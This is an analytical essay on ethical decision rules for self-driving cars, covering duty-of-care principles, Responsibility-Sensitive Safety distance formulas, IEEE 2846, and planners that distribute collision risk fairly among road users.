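The basic principle of this view is that the car owes a strict duty of care to each road user and may not breach its duty to one to resolve a conflict with another. So if a pedestrian is ahead and a cyclist is in the next lane, the car brakes in its lane. It does the same if there are five pedestrians, because its duty to the cyclist is no weaker when more people are in danger.

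To put this into software, the group draws three boundaries around the car. Other people's movements within the outermost boundary may force the car to brake uncomfortably. The middle boundary marks the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care, which depends on speed, the road surface and whether the other party is a vehicle or a vulnerable road user. The innermost boundary is the car's surface plus an allowance for sensor error, and a predicted crossing of it means a collision is imminent. The planner must never choose a trajectory that brings a new person inside the middle boundary, assuming that others behave reasonably.

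This principle protects the cyclist more strongly than a ban on steering harm onto people, because it also forbids the car to pass too close to her. Suppose the duty of care requires 1.5 m beside a cyclist, and the only way to miss a pedestrian would leave 0.5 m. The car would probably touch nobody if it swerved, but the principle requires it to stay in its lane and hit the pedestrian. American law is less strict, because the defence that D'Amato and colleagues rely on allows a court to weigh the harm avoided against the harm caused. They replace that weighing with a simpler test of whether there is a collision, however severe. Read literally, their rule would also forbid a car to scrape an empty parked car to avoid hitting a pedestrian, which cannot be right and conflicts with the German Ethics Commission's rule that people come before property.

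The group cites Thomson in support because she held that rights can outweigh the general good. But in the same 1985 article she allowed the bystander to turn the trolley, and the group's principle forbids a car to do anything similar.

### When a car may break a traffic rule

A car required never to injure anyone and never to break a traffic rule will sometimes be unable to meet both requirements. Suppose a cyclist strays from a bike lane into the car's path, too close for the car to avoid a collision by braking alone. The opposite lane is empty, but the car would have to cross a double yellow line illegally to enter it.

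D'Amato and colleagues let the car cross the line, and they have good legal authority for this. In *Leming v. Texas*, the state's highest criminal court said that leaving a lane is not an offence if it is prudent to do so to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed. American courts also recognise a more general defence of necessity. In a Californian case about reckless driving to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody can be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Florida's version of the defence requires that the defendant faced a real and imminent danger they did not intentionally create, had no reasonable way to avoid it except by breaking the law, and prevented more harm than they caused.

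When the planner predicts a collision, it works down this list until it finds a trajectory that the car can follow:

1. Avoid the collision, keep the required distance from everyone, and obey the traffic code.
2. Avoid the collision and obey the code, but give up the required distance from the person or object that the car is about to hit.
3. Avoid the collision by breaking a traffic rule, provided that the car keeps its distance from everyone else and can then return to lawful driving or stop safely.
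4. If no trajectory avoids the collision, brake and steer as hard as possible to make it less severe, still keeping the required distance from everyone else.

If the opposite lane is empty, the planner reaches the third step and crosses the line. If a car is coming the other way, crossing would endanger its driver, so the planner goes to the fourth step and brakes in its lane. It also may not cross into a lane it can't see, because a court could call that negligent. By the same reasoning, a car may briefly exceed the speed limit if that is the only way to avoid a collision.

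A human who created an emergency may lose the defence of necessity. D'Amato and colleagues sensibly decline to apply this limit to the software. A car that has caused a dangerous situation should still break a traffic rule to avoid injuring someone, and the company can answer for the original mistake later.

When nobody is in imminent danger, the car must obey any explicit rule, even if most human drivers ignore it. Where the traffic code leaves room for judgement, with phrases such as "when safe to do so", the car may choose the manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is reasonable. For instance, if the code lets drivers cross the centre line to get round an obstruction, the car may treat a double-parked van as one.

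### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

D'Amato and colleagues do not give a number for the distance that the duty of care requires. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at Intel's driver-assistance company Mobileye, had already proposed a way to calculate one in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care.

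They start with a car in the middle of a busy motorway, with other vehicles on every side. Nothing it does can guarantee that none of them will hit it, and a car that had to avoid such positions would have to stay in the car park. Their aim is therefore a car that never causes a collision and that makes allowance for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It follows five rules, here slightly reworded:

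1. Do not run into the vehicle in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way when others fail to give it.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

The third rule covers a car with a green light when another vehicle is stuck in the junction. The car has priority, but it must stop if it has room to.

The first rule needs a definition of a safe following distance. RSS considers the worst case that a driver should reasonably expect. The car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and happens to be accelerating during that moment. It then brakes, but less hard than the car in front. The safe distance is the smallest gap at which the two cars still do not touch:

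d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | smallest safe gap between the cars | 25.7 m |
| v_r | speed of the rear car | 15 m/s |
| v_f | speed of the front car | 15 m/s |
| ρ | response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | greatest acceleration of the rear car while it responds | 2 m/s² |
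| b_r | least braking that the rear car will then apply | 4 m/s² |
| b_f | greatest braking expected of the front car | 8 m/s² |

In the example, both cars are doing 54 km/h. While the rear car responds, it travels 7.5 m at its original speed and another 0.25 m from accelerating to 16 m/s. It then needs 16²/8, or 32 m, to stop, for a total of 39.75 m. The front car stops in 15²/16, or about 14.1 m, so the rear car has to start about 25.7 m behind, a gap of 1.7 seconds. If the rear car were also guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s², 9.7 m would be enough.

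Under RSS, a situation is dangerous once the gap is smaller than this, and the rear car must make a "proper response". During its response time, it may do anything except accelerate by more than a. After that, it must brake by at least b_r until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The front car must not brake harder than b_f.

A similar safe distance applies sideways, and two cars are in a dangerous situation only when they are too close in both directions. The proper response depends on which safe distance was lost last. If one car is behind another in the same lane, the rear car must brake. If two cars are side by side and one drifts towards the other, the drifting car must stop drifting. Whoever fails to respond properly is responsible for any collision that follows.

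The proof that this works starts with two cars at a safe distance. If the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response is designed to prevent a collision from that point, so the cars do not touch before the gap is safe again or they have stopped. The same argument applies to every later dangerous moment, so if everyone on the road responded properly, there would be no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the part about following distances with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

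Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof because they thought test driving could never provide enough evidence. To show that a car's decisions cause no more than one death in a billion hours of driving, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planning software.

### Helping without causing another accident

A car that followed only the first four rules could let another driver drift into it, since the other driver would be responsible. The fifth rule requires the car to get out of the way if it can. This is a duty to help, because the car must prevent a collision that someone else is causing. The rule's final clause makes this duty subject to the duty not to harm.

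RSS defines the limit precisely. The car predicts where the other vehicle will go if its driver changes nothing, and looks for a manoeuvre that avoids the collision and ends at a safe distance. The manoeuvre is "legal" only if it respects the proper response that the car owes to everybody else, and if the car brakes and swerves no harder than others are entitled to expect. For example, the car may not escape a drifting lorry by braking so hard that the driver behind, who kept a proper distance, cannot stop. The car must take a legal manoeuvre if one exists, but otherwise the rule requires nothing.

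Under RSS, if a pedestrian steps out and braking is not enough, the car must swerve into the next lane if it is clear. If a cyclist is too close in that lane, no legal manoeuvre remains and the car has to brake in its own lane. RSS does not involve comparing the two injuries or counting the people on each side. In a dilemma, it leads to the same answer as the approach of D'Amato and colleagues.

But RSS is less demanding about how hard the car brakes. Once a collision is certain, RSS requires only the minimum braking, b_r, whereas D'Amato and colleagues require the car to brake as hard as it can. The car that hits a pedestrian at about 32 km/h when it brakes at 7 m/s² would hit her at about 41 km/h if it braked at only 4 m/s². If regulators had set b_r at 4 m/s², the gentler braking would still be a proper response, although the car could have hurt her less by braking harder. A sensible engineer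 would make the car brake harder anyway, but because of a duty to reduce harm, which RSS does not contain.

The formal rule also considers only collisions that involve the car itself. In Goodall's example, a self-driving car stopped in traffic can shield a pedestrian from a distracted driver by staying where it is. Under RSS, the distracted driver has failed to respond properly, and pulling into an empty lane is a legal manoeuvre, so the car must move. The pedestrian's death would count as an accident between her and the distracted driver. Most people would probably say that the car helped cause it, which is consistent with the wording of the fifth rule but not with the mathematics.

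### Assumed limits on what others will do

The guarantee that a car will not run into the one ahead holds only if the car in front brakes no harder than b_f. If the car in front in the example braked at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8 m/s², the safe gap would be 28.5 m. A car following at 25.7 m could then hit it at about 17 km/h, even though the following car did what RSS requires.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a higher value of b_f, the hardest braking the car assumes from the vehicle ahead, makes the model safer but the driving more timid. If the car allowed for unlimited braking, it would have to treat every moving vehicle as stationary and stay 39.75 m behind at 54 km/h, which they say would stop traffic from flowing normally. They think regulators should choose the value. That seems right, because we can't work out from physics how much braking it is reasonable to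 expect. The choice divides risk between the two drivers and determines which of them is to blame.

D'Amato and colleagues have the opposite worry, that the RSS following distance is considerably larger than the law requires. In an emergency, a larger margin can rule out an evasive manoeuvre. If the car owes an oncoming driver a very generous distance, it is not permitted to cross the centre line to avoid a pedestrian, even when there is room, and so it hits the pedestrian.

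For pedestrians, the most important assumption in RSS is who has priority. Pedestrians have it on a residential street, so the car must allow for the possibility that a person standing in the road will set off in any direction. If she has a response time of 0.5 s and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², she could move 50 cm, and the car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around her. On a faster road with a pavement, cars have priority and may assume that people will stay on the pavement. If someone steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible. A collision with a pedestrian who steps out 15 m ahead could therefore be the car's fault on a residential street but the pedestrian's on a faster road.

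### Blameless and preventable

The assumption about pavements would allow a car to drive at the full speed limit past a group of children with a ball. Many drivers would slow down, and a jury in California might well find that reasonable care required it. If so, RSS requires less than the duty it is supposed to interpret. The fifth rule doesn't fix this, because it applies only once the situation is dangerous, and by then the car may be going too fast to avoid a collision.

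Hidden people are a harder case, because a car that allowed for anything that might be behind a building, moving at any speed, could never pull out of a side road. RSS therefore lets the car assume that hidden road users move at reasonable speeds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that it may assume a child behind a parked car will not jump into its path. Their fourth rule requires care where visibility is limited, but how much care depends entirely on what speed a regulator considers reasonable for a child.

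They also describe a motorway crash for which nobody is clearly responsible. A self-driving car follows another car at a safe distance. The car in front swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle, which the self-driving car cannot avoid. The self-driving car has done nothing wrong, because it was entitled to assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front. The driver who swerved behaved badly but hit nothing. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 10 m/s² would need 45 m to stop for a hidden obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that as a required following distance because ordinary drivers often follow much more closely.

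A defender can reply that every account of reasonable care has to tolerate some preventable injuries, since the only way to prevent them all is not to drive. That is a good reason to permit some risk, but it doesn't show that human habits set the right limit, especially for a machine that never gets impatient and whose passengers may not mind arriving a minute later. If a car can easily prevent an injury for which it would not be to blame, non-maleficence surely gives its makers some reason to have it do so.

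### Everyday conflicts that the law does not settle

D'Amato and colleagues promised that developers could apply their principles with "no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate". Their promise is more plausible for emergencies than for ordinary traffic, where people's interests conflict but nobody is about to be hit. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goodness behind a wheel* that research on moral judgement in traffic has dealt almost exclusively with dramatic, high-stakes cases.

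For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues at Delft University of Technology interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and six from industry. They first asked what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, legality, fairness, comfort and emissions. They then showed the specialists a video of an everyday situation in which a car is behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. A double yellow line forbids overtaking, the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger is in a hurry to reach a meeting.

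Only one specialist, the only one with a background in the law on automated vehicles, explicitly said that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others thought it should overtake, arguing that staying behind could disrupt traffic and so increase risk, and that a car close behind can be stressful for the cyclist. The specialists cited safety both as a reason to avoid a risky manoeuvre and as a reason to keep traffic flowing. Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from these answers: safety always comes first, obeying the law is the default, and the car may depart from the law within tight limits when obeying it would defeat more important values and overtaking is fully safe.

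The study is small, and the researchers asked what the car would do, so those who said what it should do were volunteering an opinion. Some also expected an impatient human to take over and overtake, which is impossible in a driverless car. Still, these opinions conflict with the principles of D'Amato and colleagues. Nobody is about to be hit, so those principles would keep the car behind the cyclist for as long as the line continued.

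The law covers this case, but the specialists thought it gave a bad result. D'Amato and colleagues would have developers take such cases to regulators. They argue that if self-driving cars strictly obey the traffic code, lawmakers can change how all of them behave by changing the code. One of the people interviewed mentioned that British drivers may already pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph, so such an exception is workable. For a fleet of thousands of cars, going to regulators is better than letting each company decide which lines its cars may cross, although the cars may have to crawl behind cyclists until the law changes.

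On other points the law does give little guidance. The model traffic code that American states adapt requires a "reasonable and prudent" following distance, but it does not say how long a car may stay close behind a nervous cyclist. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) supplies numbers based on studies of cyclists and drivers. It treats anything under 8 m as too close for the cyclist and 5 s as the longest she will tolerate a car close behind her, and it makes the car look for a new plan when it breaks such limits.

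The Delft group then scored the possible plans in a simulation, described in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025). A car on a road with a 30 km/h limit approaches a cyclist doing 5 km/h from behind. It can stay behind, or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. At each moment, each plan gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well it serves each of three people: a policymaker who wants cars to keep to their lane, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants space and does not want a car behind her for long. The program averages each person's scores over the manoeuvre, then combines them according to the weight given to each person. An extra factor lowers the total when the weights are unequal, and reduces it to zero if anyone's weight is zero.

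With equal weights, the overtake with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could make a different plan win. The result also depends on how the researchers turned each interest into a number. A car that is one metre over the centre line still gets about 0.82 out of 1 from the policymaker, whereas a police officer would judge only whether it had crossed the line. Suryana and colleagues recognise this problem and do not recommend the winning plan.

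The ranking is still a useful warning. Adding up everyone's interests allowed the driver's saved time to partly offset the harm of passing close to the cyclist. The duty of care rules out this trade-off because the car owes her the required distance, whatever anyone else would gain. This excludes the plan ranked first, though it doesn't determine when the car should overtake.

### IEEE 2846 and the industry

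Companies have developed several models of this kind. D'Amato and colleagues describe NVIDIA's Safety Force Field, in which each road user claims a space and steers to avoid overlapping with others' spaces, and the Rulebooks of the robotaxi developer Motional, which rank rules by priority. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to human-driven cars, as a system that automatically brakes to restore a safe distance. All such models depend on assumptions about other people, and the industry has concentrated on agreeing what those assumptions should cover.

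The result is IEEE 2846, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in April 2022. For a set of common traffic scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that a developer must consider. It doesn't require RSS or any other model. IEEE's working group excludes errors in perception and prediction from the standard's scope, so a car could comply and still hit a pedestrian its cameras missed. The group also warns that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

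The group has since added two documents, according to IEEE (2026). IEEE 3321, from April 2025, explains step by step how to apply the standard, including how to choose and check values for the assumptions. IEEE 2846a, an amendment from May 2026, covers more scenarios and more kinds of road user. An Intel employee chaired the group until 2022, when Francesca Favarò of Waymo took over. By May 2026, its eight voting members were Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, NVIDIA, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Their membership shows that much of the industry accepts the need for explicit assumptions, but it doesn't show that any of their cars run RSS.

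In *Being good (at driving)*, Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) observe that people have tried to define good driving for over a century and still lack a framework that brings the various principles together. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had hoped that regulators would at least set the numbers, but developers still choose them under IEEE 2846 and its companion guide. Government agencies such as the US Department of Transportation attend the IEEE group's meetings only occasionally, as observers.

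## The view that risk should be shared fairly among road users

The duty of care sets a minimum distance from each road user, but not how a car should use any space beyond it. When a car overtakes a cyclist on a narrow road, it can give her more space only by moving closer to the oncoming traffic. This lowers her risk and slightly raises the risk to the car's occupant and the oncoming drivers. Each position the car could take divides the risk among them differently, even though no collision is imminent.

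On this view, the duty not to cause harm applies to how a self-driving car divides risk among road users. The car should keep everyone's risk low and should not leave a few people with most of the risk that remains. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of the harm to a given person, so a 10% chance of an injury rated 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 is a risk of 0.06. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich points out in *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly* that software which decides when to brake and how much distance to keep also implicitly decides who bears more risk. A car makes such decisions throughout every trip, but it may never face a dilemma.

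### Harm relative to exposure

The fifth of Bonnefon and colleagues' twenty recommendations concerns the fair distribution of risk. Researchers would first use collision statistics to find which groups suffer more harm than their time on the road would explain. Suppose cyclists account for 4% of the hours people spend on a city's roads but 12% of the deaths, while people in cars account for 60% of the hours and 30% of the deaths. The cyclists' share of deaths is three times their share of hours, while the car occupants' is half. Regulators could then require manufacturers to show how their cars will lower the cyclists' ratio. The cars might slow down near cyclists and give them more room, even if this leaves less room for other people.

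The size of the gap depends on how researchers measure exposure. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest using hours, and per hour a cyclist in this city is six times as likely to be killed as a car occupant. If cars travel three times as fast as bicycles, the cyclist is eighteen times as likely to be killed per kilometre. Hours are a reasonable measure of how long someone is exposed to danger, but kilometres are better for comparing two ways of making the same trip.

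Bonnefon and colleagues attach the conditions that cars must be able to detect the group reliably and that the total harm to every other group must not rise above its current level. If research supports it, manufacturers could also program extra caution around people whose movements are hard to predict or who cannot easily get out of the way, such as young children, wheelchair users, and blind pedestrians who may not hear an electric car. Bonnefon and colleagues deny that this would mean valuing a cyclist's safety above anyone else's, and describe it as correcting an inequality that partly results from how people drive now.

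The condition about other groups makes the recommendation compatible with non-maleficence, since no group may end up less safe than it is today. But the condition is loose, because it uses today's roads as the baseline. Suppose 100 car occupants and 40 cyclists now die in the city each year. One setting for self-driving cars would reduce these figures to 40 and 30, and another would reduce them to 55 and 20. Both settings satisfy the condition. The second does more for cyclists, but someone who wanted the least total harm would reject it because five more people would die each year than under the first. The condition also applies only to whole groups over time, so it allows a car to raise one oncoming driver's risk at a particular moment.

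### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, described a planner designed to follow the European recommendations. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in February 2023, and the code is open for anyone to inspect. The planner repeats four steps:

1. Generate many candidate trajectories, and estimate the risk that each one puts on every road user.
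2. Sort the trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above a cap on acceptable risk, and valid.
3. Calculate a cost for each trajectory in the best level that contains any.
4. Carry out the trajectory with the lowest cost, then start again at the next time step.

The planner's cost function combines risk with comfort and travel time, but if no valid trajectory exists, the planner compares risks alone.

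The cap works like a speed limit, which already fixes how much danger society accepts in return for travel. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the cap and staying behind her would not, the car has to stay behind, however much time its occupant loses. Geisslinger and colleagues want the public to debate openly how much risk it will accept in exchange for mobility, and they don't propose a number themselves.

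The planner uses a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to predict where each road user will be at each moment. Each prediction gives the most likely position and a spread of possible positions around it. The planner then uses this spread and the shapes of the two road users to calculate how likely they are to collide.

The harm model begins with the sudden change in a person's speed in a collision. For road user A, hit by road user B, it is:

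Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car doing 36 km/h hits a cyclist doing 18 km/h who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle. If they are travelling in the same direction, her speed changes by about 17 km/h and the car's by 1 km/h. If they meet head-on, hers changes by about 51 km/h and the car's by 3 km/h.

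A second formula turns this change of speed into a harm between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

H is the probability of at least a serious injury, and it rises with Δv along an S-shaped curve. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people with and without a vehicle's protection. The constant c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The model leaves out age, sex and property damage, and it does not rank death against lifelong disability.

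Leaving out personal characteristics avoids some of the problem with the helmeted motorcyclist, since the planner has no information about who is wearing a helmet. But the formula still includes mass. A heavy car changes speed less in a collision than a light one, so the formula assigns its occupants less harm, which somewhat favours directing risk towards them. This is easier to defend than targeting a rider for wearing a helmet, since a heavy car also endangers others.

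Each person's risk changes along a trajectory, and the planner records only the highest value. A car that stays very close to a cyclist for two seconds therefore scores the same as one that is equally close for an instant. Geisslinger and colleagues chose the highest value because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent, so the planner could not simply combine them.

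### The cost function

The planner combines four measures of how a trajectory distributes risk:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

| Term | Principle | How the planner calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| J_B | Least overall risk ("Bayes") | average of everyone's risks |
| J_E | Equality | average difference between two people's risks |
| J_M | Protection of the worst-off ("maximin") | greatest harm anyone could suffer, raised to the power γ |
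| J_R | Responsibility | sum of each person's risk multiplied by that person's responsibility r |

The weights w determine how much each principle matters. J_B is the least-total-harm view applied to risk, because the number of people in a scene is the same for every trajectory. J_E penalizes lowering the average risk by concentrating it on one person. J_M depends only on how bad the worst possible injury would be, not on its probability. Because that probability is usually tiny, Geisslinger and colleagues added the exponent γ, which is at least 1, to make this term smaller.

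The responsibility term, J_R, gives less weight to the risk of someone who created the danger. The planner calculates the area each road user could reach while obeying the traffic rules. If a predicted collision lies outside a person's area, the planner can assign them some responsibility, from 0 to just below 1. Drivers also get a little responsibility for the mass of their vehicles, and a driver who runs into the vehicle ahead is responsible for that collision. The term is partly a deterrent to pedestrians who might walk in front of self-driving cars because they know the cars will stop.

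This method cannot draw Kauppinen's distinction between a careless pedestrian and one who is running for his life, as Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge. A more common problem involves young children. A child who chases a ball into the road leaves the area she could lawfully reach, and since the planner does not consider age, it could discount her risk as it would a reckless adult's. Her full risk still counts under the other two principles, so she would keep some protection, but it is hard to see what justifies any discount.

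J_R has the same weight as J_B so that the car can never gain by endangering a responsible person for no benefit. This works only if J_R is also an average, but the 2022 formula makes it a sum. Under that formula, with four road users and a responsibility of 0.5, each unit of risk to the responsible person adds a quarter of a unit through J_B and subtracts half a unit through J_R. Dividing J_R by the number of road users would fix the problem, and is presumably what Geisslinger and colleagues intended.

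### Two options and three people

Suppose a car can take one of two trajectories. Option A puts all the risk on a pedestrian. Option B moves the car away from her and towards a cyclist and a barrier. These risks are much higher than in ordinary driving, but they show where the principles differ.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's risk | 0.06 | 0.012 |
| Cyclist's risk | 0 | 0.02 |
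| Occupant's risk | 0 | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.06 | 0.062 |
| Highest individual risk | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Average difference between two people | 0.04 | 0.012 |

Someone who wants the least total risk will choose A, while someone who wants to protect the person at greatest risk will choose B, which halves the highest risk and adds only 0.002 to the total. A cap of 0.05 on any one person's risk would also exclude A. A planner that used only the terms for average risk and equality would choose B even if equality had only about a fortieth of the weight.

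B appeals strongly to anyone who thinks fairness matters at all, but it puts two people at risk who would be in no danger under A. The cyclist could complain, as she could when a car swerved towards her, that she was safe until the car moved.

A more serious problem is that the equality term can favor a trajectory that raises one person's risk and lowers nobody's. Suppose one trajectory gives a pedestrian a risk of 0.02 and a cyclist none, while a second gives the pedestrian the same risk and the cyclist 0.015. If the planner minimizes the sum of the average risk and the difference between the two risks, weighted equally, the first trajectory scores 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 and the second scores 0.0175 + 0.005 = 0.0225. If everything else is equal, the planner will choose to endanger the cyclist.

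Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. It applies to the planner regardless of how many people are present, because raising the safest person's risk reduces J_E by twice as much as it increases J_B. The equality term therefore rewards pointless risk whenever its weight is more than half the weight of average risk. Adding such risk violates non-maleficence and the spirit of the European condition that helping one group must not raise the harm to another. Engineers could avoid the problem by lowering the equality term's weight, or by first discarding any trajectory that is worse for someone than an available alternative without being better for anyone else.

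### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which did not consider risk. They tested each planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some taken from recorded traffic and others deliberately dangerous. The ethical planner gave its principles equal weight, except for responsibility, which the researchers left out because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

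Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers concentrated on the 100 highest for each group. Both planners that accounted for risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical one put considerably less risk on other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Simulated crashes supported this result less clearly, because total harm to other road users was about the same under both. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of crashes and to inaccuracies in their risk model. The similar harm is still a reason for caution about the lower risk scores, since they built the planner to produce low scores. According to the Technical University of Munich, the next step was to test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

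Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the same measures of risk in reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. Their system, EthicAR, earns rewards for progress, speed and smooth driving, but has to keep its accumulated ethical cost below a set limit. The cost covers average risk, equality and the worst possible harm, and leaves out responsibility. They trained the system on 1,300 scenarios from traffic that Waymo had recorded in American cities, replaying rare, dangerous moments more often so that it could learn from them. They then tested it on 75 scenarios it had not seen. With the strictest limit, the average risks were:

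| System | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| EthicAR, counting everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| EthicAR, counting only the car's risk | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Standard system, not counting risk | 0.398 | 0.082 |

Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. The difference between the two versions of EthicAR was small compared with the variation in results between scenarios. Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the car, but under the loosest limit, the risk to the car was lower with the selfish version, 0.025 against 0.031.

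In one scenario, a cyclist was ahead on a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic. The standard system tried to squeeze past her, while EthicAR stayed behind. However, Li and Okhrin calculated the collision probabilities for pedestrians and cyclists from the paths these people actually took, with some random error added, so the training had better information about the most vulnerable people than a car on the road would have. EthicAR also limits accumulated risk, which means that many safe seconds can make up for one dangerous manoeuvre. The Munich planner's cap would not allow such a manoeuvre as long as a safer trajectory was available.

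In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that earlier planners estimate everyone's risk from the car's point of view. A car's planner may correctly calculate that cutting in from another driver's blind spot is safe, but the other driver does not know this. They therefore calculate a second risk for each road user, based on how well that person can predict what the car will do. They compared planners that minimised the car's risk, only other road users' risk, or both together, in 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, at merges and on a motorway.

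The combined planner, which considered risk to both the car and other road users, exposed the car to between 7.5% and 8.7% more risk than the selfish planner did, but reduced the risk to each other road user by between 8.4% and 22.3%. The purely altruistic planner had the worst overall result because it put the car in considerable danger without consistently making other people much safer. The combined planner merged into narrow gaps when others could easily predict the car, and otherwise slowed down and waited for a larger gap.

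Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other road users' uncertainty by hand and simulated road users who did not react to the car. Their second kind of risk also mixes the danger of injury with what a person can know about that danger. Non-maleficence gives some reason to avoid frightening people, since Bonnefon and colleagues include psychological integrity in the principle. But a planner that adds the two could accept a slightly higher chance of hitting someone to make the car easier to predict, and few people would want that if they understood the trade-off.

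### Leben's algorithm and the Ethical Valence Theory

In 2017, Derek Leben proposed a stricter way to protect the worst-off, which he developed in his later book *Ethics for Robots*. There he treats moral theories as attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested beings. He wants engineers to work on that problem directly instead of copying people's moral psychology. His solution comes from John Rawls, who asked which principles people would agree to if they did not know which position in society they would occupy.

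Leben's algorithm estimates each person's chance of surviving under each available action, then selects the action for which the lowest chance is highest. If the figures in the example were chances of death, the person at greatest risk would have a 94% chance of surviving under option A and 97% under option B, so the algorithm would select B.

Harsanyi gave people equal odds of ending up in any position, which leads them to choose the highest average. Rawls gave them no odds and thought they would protect themselves against the worst position. The difference is large when many people are in danger. Suppose one action gives a single pedestrian a 10% chance of surviving and endangers nobody else, while another gives five pedestrians an 11% chance each. Leben's rule selects the second action, although it would kill about 4.5 people on average instead of 0.9. It is very hard to believe that a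 one-percentage-point improvement for the worst-off person justifies this. A weighted sum like the Munich planner's can avoid this result because it also counts average risk.

Leben's rule also needs some limit to be suitable for ordinary driving, since the person most at risk would nearly always be safer if the car stayed parked. Geisslinger and colleagues avoid this problem by counting longer travel time against a valid trajectory.

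In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) propose a different approach called the Ethical Valence Theory. Under this theory, everyone on the road has a claim not to be hurt, which is stronger when the likely injury is worse. Each person also has a "valence", a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect that person. A "moral profile" then determines how the car weighs its occupants against people outside. The theory doesn't add claims together, so many small claims cannot outweigh one large one. It applies only in dilemmas, and an ordinary planner drives the rest of the time.

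Evans and colleagues describe two profiles. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the highest-ranked person unless this would risk severely injuring its occupants. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its occupants unless this would risk severely injuring a higher-ranked person. In their example, the car can hit another car, a wall or a young pedestrian, who has the highest rank.

| Speed of the car | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
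|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | hits the pedestrian | hits the wall |
| 27 km/h | hits the wall | hits the pedestrian |

At 27 km/h, neither collision would cause a severe injury, so each profile protects whoever it normally favours. The altruistic car hits the wall, and the egoistic car hits the pedestrian. At 54 km/h, either collision would cause a severe injury, and both choices reverse. The altruistic car now hits the pedestrian to avoid severely injuring its occupants, and the egoistic car hits the wall to avoid severely injuring the pedestrian. The altruistic profile therefore protects the pedestrian only at the lower speed, where the impact would injure her less.

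This results from a sharp threshold and from profiles that each protect only one side. Evans and colleagues accept that many compromises between the profiles are possible. The ranking is harder to defend, since in their example it depends partly on age, which the German Ethics Commission forbids. They suggest ranks could instead reflect only the type of road user, such as pedestrian or cyclist. That would bring the theory closer to the European recommendation, although the ranks would still apply only in an emergency.

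### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights only as an example. They think the weights should come from a social consensus, and that countries, cultures or even individuals might want different ones. It seems wrong to let individuals choose the weights that affect other people. A car owner may decide how much comfort to give up for a quicker journey, but not how much a cyclist's safety counts.

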